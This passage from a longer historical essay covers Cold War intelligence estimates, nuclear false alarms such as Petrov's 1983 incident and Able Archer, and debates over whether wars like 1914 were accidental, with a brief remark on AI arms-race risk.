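Each armed service favoured the estimate that suited its budget. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200, and the CIA predicted 400. The figures for mid-1961 were 200 from the Air Force, 50 from the Army and Navy, and 150 from the CIA, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The services and departments attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the August estimate.

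The Army and Navy came closest, but this does not prove that they reasoned best. Kaplan writes that the head of naval intelligence, who had worked at an American nuclear laboratory during the war, could not believe that the Soviets were clever enough to match it. For years he had refused to accept that they had tested an atomic bomb. CIA officials therefore had some reason to ignore his low missile figures.

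Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. In August 1958 he told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets must have tested far more than six ICBMs. Convair needed at least 20 tests before a missile was ready, so he argued that the Soviets could not go from six tests to hundreds of missiles within a few years. His reasoning was sound, but it gave equal grounds to doubt the forecast of hundreds of missiles. Lanphier concluded instead that somebody was hiding the tests. A committee looked for them, found none, and suspected that his sources had counted shorter-range missiles.

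By April 1960 another committee had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm none except the known test range. Proctor and his colleagues calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to miss. The Air Force answered that American spies had not looked everywhere, and the intelligence staff of its bomber command suggested that the missiles were in barns and monasteries. If analysts treat a failure to find missiles as evidence that the missiles are well hidden, only a search of the whole country can correct the estimate.

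The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June repeated this as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, reported in 1961 that the boasts were a bluff. Khrushchev presumably hoped to gain bargaining power, especially over Berlin. But his exaggeration also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles, so it may itself have been a blunder.

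American politicians also used the gap for their own purposes. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, took up Lanphier's claims, and Gresham lists the supposed gaps among the key issues of the 1960 election, which John Kennedy won. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the new alarm. But he would not reveal the U-2 flights or the radar in Turkey that supported his view, so his calm seemed complacent to senators who knew only the Air Force figures.

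### The satellites and the build-up

The U-2 could photograph test centres but not the whole Soviet Union. Eisenhower halted the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. They ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. Further missions showed that suspected missile sites were either something else or barely under construction. In September 1961 the agencies, which also had Penkovsky's reports, cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

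Ruhl and Belfield, citing the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, write that the 1961 estimate gave exactly four Soviet ICBMs. Analysts settled on that number later. The corrected 1961 estimate was still too high, but it was close enough to show that the United States, with about 40 missiles, was ahead.

After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, as Bird and Bird note. These programmes were well under way when the Kennedy administration learned, within its first year, that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The administration still continued the build-up, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a fleet of submarines armed with Polaris missiles.

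Part of the American missile buildup could be justified without counting Soviet missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had argued in 1959 that the number of American weapons mattered less than how many would survive a surprise attack. Minuteman missiles in underground silos and Polaris missiles at sea were much safer than bombers parked on airfields. But RAND's calculations also relied on inflated estimates. Its analysts had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles, so they thought it cautious to test their conclusions with 150 or 250. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50 by mid-1961. The false estimate probably explains the speed of the buildup better than its final size.

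### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other states in signing a convention that banned them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. The Politburo and the General Staff made the main decisions, and an outwardly civilian organisation called Biopreparat developed agents against people, animals and crops.

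Soviet officials appear to have believed that the United States was cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reached this view in their history of the Soviet programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes. They think American intelligence may have strengthened the belief when it fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American programme in the late 1960s. They call this deception "a horrendous mistake". *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how some of the hints were passed through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was secretly working for the Americans.

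If Soviet leaders believed this material, they were responding to a threat their rival had invented. It is uncertain how much difference the deception made. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet suspicion predated the deception, and write only that the deception may have reinforced it. They also learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. People who worked on an illegal programme have a motive to recall that the other side was doing the same, and the officials who wanted the programme funded had a motive to claim it.

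Soviet leaders knew they were violating the convention. After a leading scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, they debated how to cover it up as Britain and the United States protested. The journalist David Hoffman obtained internal documents on this, and History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reported their release in English.

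A government may knowingly break a treaty because it wrongly believes the other side broke it first. However, fear of American cheating does not fully explain this case. A secret arsenal cannot deter anyone, so the fear could at most justify keeping the means to retaliate. The cover-up also came almost two decades after the convention, when the programme already supported its own institutes and careers. The case is probably a mixture of blunder and malice, and nobody can say in what proportion without the records of the original decisions.

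### Did the estimates usually run too high?

Wohlstetter later became the best-known critic of the idea that exaggerated threats drive arms races. In two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He also argued that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. If he was right, the two countries were rivals, but the United States was not building more and more weapons in response to inflated estimates.

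Both sides of the debate have sometimes stretched this argument. A letter in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) points out that Wohlstetter did not claim the United States was spending too little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American institute that builds on his work, objects to what it calls the "action-reaction" narrative, in which critics treat almost any American weapons programme as unnecessary and blame it for the Soviet response. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, was more cautious. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but found it reasonable in broad terms because each country treated the other as its main enemy and watched the other's weapons programmes almost desperately.

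Wohlstetter's evidence rules out a general law that intelligence agencies inflate threats, and other examples support him. The Soviet atomic bomb came almost four years earlier than American officials expected, according to Houghton, even though they had correctly judged by 1944 that Germany would not have one in time. Penkovsky exposed Khrushchev's bluff but also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually build many missiles. It did so quickly, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

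Forecasts that were too low in the 1960s do not make the forecasts of 1957 to 1961 any more accurate. Analysts in both periods had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and a wrong guess could make all their forecasts too high or all of them too low. An underestimate can also cause alarm later, when the rival's forces turn out to be larger than expected. The German bomb and the missile gap are famous because the fears proved false, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such fears are false. In other races, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, the rival really was building up its forces.

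### When it makes sense to guess high

An analyst can have good reasons to lean towards a high figure. Suppose a government must plan for a certain number of enemy missiles, and each missile it fails to expect does three times as much harm as each one it wrongly expects. It should raise its figure until there is only a 25% chance that the enemy has more, because being too high is then three times as likely as being too low, which offsets the difference in harm. If every number from 0 to 200 is equally likely, the government should plan for 150, although the average is 100. Even with sound judgment, its figure will be too high three times out of four.

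This reasoning justifies a cautious plan, but 150 is not a best guess about the enemy. If a president or a newspaper takes it for one, the enemy looks 50% stronger than the evidence suggests. Overestimates also compound when several analysts each add a margin for caution. If one adds 25% to a factory's size, another adds 25% to its working hours and a third adds 25% to the number of factories, the forecast almost doubles. The bomber estimate likewise rested on a generous assumption at each step.

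The three-to-one ratio may also be wrong. It reflects the view, which Richard Perle held, that an overestimate only wastes money, and it leaves out the harm of frightening the rival into building more. If that harm makes an overestimate as bad as an underestimate, the government in the example should go back to planning for 100.

A state's rival may also be planning cautiously. In February 1960 American analysts tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would want for an attack on American forces. They recognised that Soviet planners might expect their missiles to perform well and so need fewer of them, but the CIA (1960) expected those planners "to use conservative assumptions in making so vital a calculation" and so to want more. When each government allows for the other's caution in this way, both forecasts can rise without any new evidence about what either is building.

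Ruhl and Belfield accept that the scientists of 1942 were right to press for a bomb, given how little they knew. They advise collecting better intelligence and judging it soberly before starting a sprint. They think this matters especially for AI, because software is harder to verify than a missile and, as the engineer Missy Cummings has argued, an adversary can fake progress fairly easily. A rival that believed the pretence might spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

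## False alarms, stray weapons and misread exercises

American analysts had years to correct their mistaken estimates of the bomber and missile gaps, but officers watching for a nuclear attack had only minutes to judge a warning. A warning starts with a sensor or a spy, and somebody has to interpret it. Standard procedures may then put forces on alert, and in the worst case a leader has to decide whether to retaliate. Governments have made mistakes at each of these steps.

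### Sensors and software

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar warning system had reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had actually detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

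Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles, although this time there was no real object behind the alarm. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

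Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. But the Pentagon and the bomber command also received data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. In a report that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds and dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Brown added that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible.

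The next false alarms, about seven months later, came instead from a faulty 46-cent chip. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a message that NORAD sent continuously to other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

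On 28 May 1980 a screen at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A screen at a backup command post showed 9,000. Nobody took any action. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) lists the later counts, including 2,020 missiles at SAC and 220 at the Pentagon that had supposedly already landed. The sensors again showed nothing, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks, so officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. A fault in the suspected computer chip could explain the counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles but not 9,000, and NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

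NORAD added a software check and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, the check missed it, and SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines for the second time in four days. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false attack, so its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistakenly reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think it had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite's designers had chosen a very shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds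 reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The Soviet Union had put the system into service only that year.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also had no confirmation from radar, so he reported a false alarm. Alarms went up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. This casts doubt on the popular version, repeated in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that he kept the warning from his superiors when protocol called for retaliation. Pavel Podvig had called the incident "all but disastrous" in an article with Forden and Postol, but he told Korducki (2025) for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that "nobody would've pressed the button." Petrov still made a difficult and correct judgment, and he believed that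 investigators afterwards tried to blame him for the system's flaws.

### A search that produced its own evidence

The Soviet Union also used spies to look for signs of an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) describes a directive of February 1983 that gave KGB stations abroad seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing, and to report on some matters at least every two weeks. A rise in blood stocks has many innocent causes, so it was weaker evidence of an attack than activity at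 missile depots might have been.

When a station watches many weak signs, at least one will usually look suspicious by chance. Suppose it watches 20 independent signs, and each has a 10% chance of looking odd in any fortnight for innocent reasons. The chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the officers report only what looks odd, headquarters will receive a warning in most fortnights, even in a peaceful year.

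Officers also had a motive to report signs of a threat. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. He never believed in the threat, but he thought some of the reports the station sent in the summer of 1983 may have fed the alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, which reproduces an appendix to the official history of US foreign policy. Headquarters could easily mistake a report written to satisfy its request for independent evidence that the request was justified.

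RYaN also had a computer model that combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including agents' reports (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*). It calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power. Adding more factors could not correct for reports that were biased in the same direction. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, worried about faulty indicators and wanted constant judgments on whether a development was really a crisis.

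Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid. Since early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, American ships and aircraft had been deliberately approaching Soviet borders. "These actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did," according to a history by the US National Security Agency. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. It said their range was 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet specialists feared it was 2,500, enough to reach Moscow. RYaN supplied false evidence for a fear that American policy had partly created on purpose.

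### Able Archer

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. It ended a larger set of manoeuvres, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights in radio silence. That year's exercise tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The KGB had already told its stations that a real attack might come under cover of an exercise.

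Soviet air forces in East Germany went on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, later calculated that at least 108 fighter-bombers would have been ready to take off within 30 minutes if the alert order applied to every regiment. He saw the first report on 5 November and advised his commander to keep watching without raising the American alert level. A second report, from December, described Soviet preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was not certain what he would have advised if he had known this in November. KGB analysts had predicted that a Western attack would start from the alert level that NATO was simulating.

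In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the White House, concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The board was most critical of the American intelligence estimates of 1984, in which analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, while admitting that they did not know how those leaders made decisions. The board thought the analysts should have set out alternative explanations and compared the risks of being wrong about each.

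The historian Simon Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In the archives of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies, he found that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that those countries' observers had watched Able Archer calmly. The board, by contrast, had relied on Western files and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, so it had to infer what people in Moscow were thinking.

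Recollections from the Soviet military support parts of both accounts. General Viktor Yesin remembered that the missile forces went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff moved to a protected command post, but he also said, "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise". Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, recalled frightening moments but no sense of an immediate threat, and thought that the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. American intelligence officials told Perroots in a reply that only air units had raised their readiness, so if Yesin is right about the missile forces, American intelligence missed their alert.

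The National Security Archive argues that the scare was real, but it found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The records therefore document a general fear of war in 1983, but not an expectation of attack that week. The danger was that an American alert in response to the Soviet one could have looked like the preparations the KGB was seeking, and so led to inadvertent escalation. The debate about the documents continues, and in 2025 the State Department deleted records of the episode from its official history, as the National Security Archive (2025) reported.

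### Procedures and stray weapons

On 3 June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, who had instructions to alert bomber crews on any indication of an attack, sent them to their aircraft within two minutes. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because an attack could destroy the bombers on the ground and starting their engines did not commit anyone to war.

The response later that night is harder to defend. All the command posts already believed the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders. He wanted to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no missiles were coming.

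A rival may notice such precautions. After newspapers reported the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, wording that a senior State Department adviser considered "gratuitously insulting". Reporters later asked whether an American alert might prompt a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a US defence official said he hoped that the Soviet Union had the same safeguards.

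During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, routine activities continued because nobody had thought to stop them. On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters that went to escort him home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, because their unit had replaced its conventional ones when the alert level rose. Maultsby ran out of fuel but glided back to Alaska and landed. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to President Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear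 bomber.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance, at a time when the two countries were not in a crisis. The missile carried no warhead and crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan tracked it and did not retaliate. India could have ended Pakistan's uncertainty within minutes, but it did not use the hotline between the two armies and said nothing publicly for two days. It then blamed a technical malfunction, and its air force later dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. A single missile that hit nothing important did not look like the start of a war, but it might have during the air clashes over Kashmir three years earlier.

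### Decisions with minutes to spare

None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached the president while it was in progress, but one apparently came close. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, heard the story from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he wanted to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order a response. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

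The date of the call to Brzezinski is disputed. The National Security Archive placed it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and lasted about half an hour, while officers dismissed the November alarm within six minutes. If the call came in June, the duty officers may have already decided that the data were false while Brzezinski was still preparing to recommend retaliation.

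A commander cut off from his superiors has even less help. On the day of Maultsby's flight in 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. They had been out of contact with Moscow, the submarine was extremely hot, and it carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have questioned this story, so it is uncertain how close B-59 came to firing.

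### Why organisations fail in these ways

*Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, offers two alternatives to explaining a state's behaviour by what its leader wanted. In one of them, the organisational model, much of what a government does comes from routines that its agencies developed earlier for other purposes. Soviet troops shipped their missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but then built the launch sites in the layout they used at home and with little camouflage, so American analysts recognised them in photographs. This could have happened without anyone in Moscow wanting the sites to be so visible. Maultsby's flight can be explained in the same way. Kennedy did not choose to send a spy plane towards the Soviet Union that day, but the flight was part of a standing programme that nobody had cancelled.

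In Allison's bureaucratic model, decisions result from bargaining between officials with different interests. After Able Archer, Britain warned the United States about the Soviet reaction. Some American officials suspected that the British Foreign Office's only aim was to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles, and the State Department prepared a sceptical account to discourage the British. Some American analysts thought that Andropov had encouraged fear of an attack to win the military's support for his rise to power. If so, RYaN was partly a domestic political manoeuvre, and the misperception it produced was a side effect. But the evidence for this motive is thin, and Andropov also expressed his fears in private.

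In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so each step sets off the next quickly and leaves little time to intervene. American missile warning had both features up to the point where bomber crews started their engines. After that, SAC needed further decisions from senior leaders before it could send the bombers to attack, so the link between a false warning and a war was much looser. Perrow's theory is better at explaining why false alarms keep happening than at predicting how often one will end in disaster.

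Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the more hopeful view that organisations can handle dangerous technology safely if they give safety priority, train people well, learn from mistakes and build in backups. Sagan found more support for Perrow, partly because backups can cause new failures. In the 1960s, for example, SAC kept a bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the crew who were supposed to report whether there had been an attack.

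The alarms of 1980 fit Sagan's argument well, because NORAD's line-check message was a safeguard that became the source of the false attack warnings. His claim that organisations learn poorly has more mixed support. NORAD changed the format of the message, added a display of what it was transmitting, and had SAC compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors before alerting crews. These were sensible corrections, but they dealt with the last failure, and GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 1985 that false events had continued despite fixes costing more than $16 million.

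### Does survival show that the systems were safe?

Brown told Carter in 1979 that "the systems worked as designed", and Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They had good evidence. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences in that period, and none led to the final stage, which would have included the president. In the two largest false alarms, independent sensors gave officers a sound reason to reject the warnings.

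However, those alarms happened when no war seemed likely. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times more likely to appear during a real attack than when there is none. If an officer initially puts the chance of an attack at one in a million, the warning raises it to about one in a thousand. In a severe crisis the officer might start at one in a thousand, and the same warning would raise the chance to about one in two. Sagan therefore thought the false alarms could have been much more dangerous during serious tension, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" even without such a coincidence.

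Four serious alarms without a disaster are also too few to show that a system is reliable. A system that mishandled half of its serious alarms would still get through four in a row one time in 16. General George Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, credited the world's escape to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

The whole Cold War is a longer record, but surviving it is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose someone starts out thinking the yearly risk of nuclear war by false alarm was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of surviving 40 years is 96% at the lower risk and 45% at the higher one, so survival raises confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 68%. Some philosophers would raise it even less, because a large enough war might leave nobody alive to observe it.

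People caught every error before it led to a nuclear launch, but other errors did kill people. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. In September 1983, Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

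A more useful measure is how many safeguards remained when each incident ended. Petrov had at least three layers of command above him, and the Soviet leadership planned to wait for actual explosions. If Orlov's account is right, the only safeguard left on B-59 was a few exhausted officers who could not ask Moscow whether a war had started.

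## How much was error and how much was intended

None of the Cold War's false alarms led to war, as critics of the idea of war by mistake would expect. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in his Foreign Affairs essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders in a crisis often look for ways to calm it. An Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel that April, but neither led to full-scale war. Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025 because Israel decided to attack.

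An accidental war is one that nobody decided to start. Quackenbush (2023) argues in *The problem with accidental war* that history has no such cases. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, note in a chapter on Taiwan that the historian Geoffrey Blainey also found them hard to identify. They think a military mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. Mann (2023) surveyed wars across many centuries in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality* and found that a handful of rulers and advisers almost always made the initial decision to fight.

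### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of a war that nobody wanted. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation two days later. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

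In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark called the leaders of 1914 "watchful but unseeing". In his account, factions inside each government competed to control foreign policy, so outsiders could not tell who spoke for the state. France and Russia had tied themselves so closely to Serbia that a Balkan quarrel could start a European war, and Russia began secret military preparations before Austria-Hungary had declared war. Clark spread responsibility widely and called the outbreak of war a tragedy rather than a crime.

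In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly accepted a war with Russia and France. His evidence included the September Programme, a list of war aims drawn up for Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg in 1914, which would have made Belgium a vassal state and put Germany at the head of a Central European economic bloc. In a later book, Fischer stressed a meeting in December 1912 at which the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war "the sooner the better". Keck (2014), in *The Great Myth*, likewise calls the war the result of deliberate German policy.

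Clark's image of sleepwalkers fits Germany's leaders poorly, since they discussed the danger of a general war and still promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support. Fischer's account does not easily explain why Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate on the night of 29 July. The September Programme was written after the fighting began, so it may record what German leaders hoped to gain from a war already under way. Few preparations followed the 1912 meeting, and an admiral who attended wrote in his diary that it had achieved almost nothing. Because Fischer concentrated on Germany, he explained less about why Russia and France acted as they did.

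In 1969 the historian Konrad Jarausch proposed a middle position, that German policy was a calculated risk. German leaders hoped that Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia quickly while Russia stood aside, which might break up the alliance against them. If Russia fought, they preferred to face it in 1914 rather than in 1917, when its army would be stronger. This view explains both the early encouragement of Austria-Hungary and the late attempt to restrain it. But it depends partly on the diary of Kurt Riezler, the chancellor's assistant, and some historians suspect that he rewrote the entries for July 1914. It is also unclear how likely German leaders thought a general war was. Their policy was a failed gamble if they put the chance at 20%, but close to a deliberate choice of war if they put it at 70%.

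The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders in Russia and Germany knew before ordering general mobilisation that it meant war. He rejected another version of the accident theory, in which the armies' timetables forced the decision on those leaders. The Tsar had not lost control of Russia's general mobilisation, since he cancelled it on the evening of 29 July and ordered it again the next day, after his foreign minister persuaded him that war was unavoidable. Trachtenberg later found little historical support for the wider idea of accidental war.

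Bethmann Hollweg did not grasp the plan to seize Liège, and that was still an organisational failure, but it matters more for how Britain entered the war than for why Germany and Russia fought each other. Jervis thought the most important German belief was the broader one that the future held either "world power or decline", and no report on a rival's plans could have corrected that belief.

The calculated-risk account seems the best of the three. Austria-Hungary intended its war on Serbia, and Germany accepted a high risk of a continental war. Nobody intended four years of fighting, but leaders can choose a war while misjudging how destructive it will be.

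### The Anglo-German naval race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of Germany's Imperial Naval Office, set out to challenge Britain at sea. The German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed the country to a large battle fleet. Tirpitz reasoned that a fleet smaller than Britain's could still be strong enough that Britain, with other rivals to worry about, would make concessions rather than risk fighting it.

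In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, and Britain and Germany both began building ships of the new type. By early 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that March that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, including battlecruisers, which were faster but more lightly armoured. Some politicians spoke of 21 or more. The German government told Britain that it would not have 13 until the end of 1912.

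| German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers | End of March 1912 | End of 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| **McKenna's forecast** | 17 | – |
| **German government's statement** | fewer than 13 | 13 |
| **Ships actually in service** | 9 | 13 |

The British forecast was almost double the true figure, and the German statement was right. McKenna's 17 included four ships that Germany was not due to start until 1910. The Admiralty had learned that German shipyards had been promised contracts early and that Krupp, the arms manufacturer, could now make guns and their mountings faster, so it assumed that Germany would build as fast as it could. American analysts later made a similar assumption about Soviet bombers. Tirpitz said he had placed the contracts early to stop the shipyards from colluding on prices. This was plausible, but a government hiding a build-up would also have needed a plausible explanation.

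The British cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six. It agreed to order four at once and four more if necessary, and Britain eventually built all eight. The cabinet justified the second four by citing Italian and Austro-Hungarian shipbuilding, so the false forecast was not the only reason for them. Still, without the scare Britain would probably have ordered fewer ships that year.

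Germany made the larger mistake. Tirpitz thought Britain could not outbuild him and was unlikely to settle its disputes with France and Russia. By 1907 Britain had settled with both, and when war began it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. The German challenge was deliberate, but it depended on misjudging how Britain would react.

British officials disagreed about whether Germany was blundering or malicious. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote that Germany was either seeking dominance or drifting without a clear plan, and that it would be dangerous either way. Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the department, replied that Germany was touchy and clumsy rather than hostile. Jervis thinks we still cannot be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct.

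The naval race also shows that a race can be only loosely connected to a war. From 1912 Germany again gave priority to its army, and by July 1914 the naval race had eased. The race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, but it did not start the July crisis.

### How often states attack out of fear

Fear of an imminent attack seems rarely to have been the main cause of war between states. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, identifies three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967. Reiter counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He drew his cases from the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, which includes conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A later version of the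 list has 79 wars up to 1997, of which three would be about 4%.

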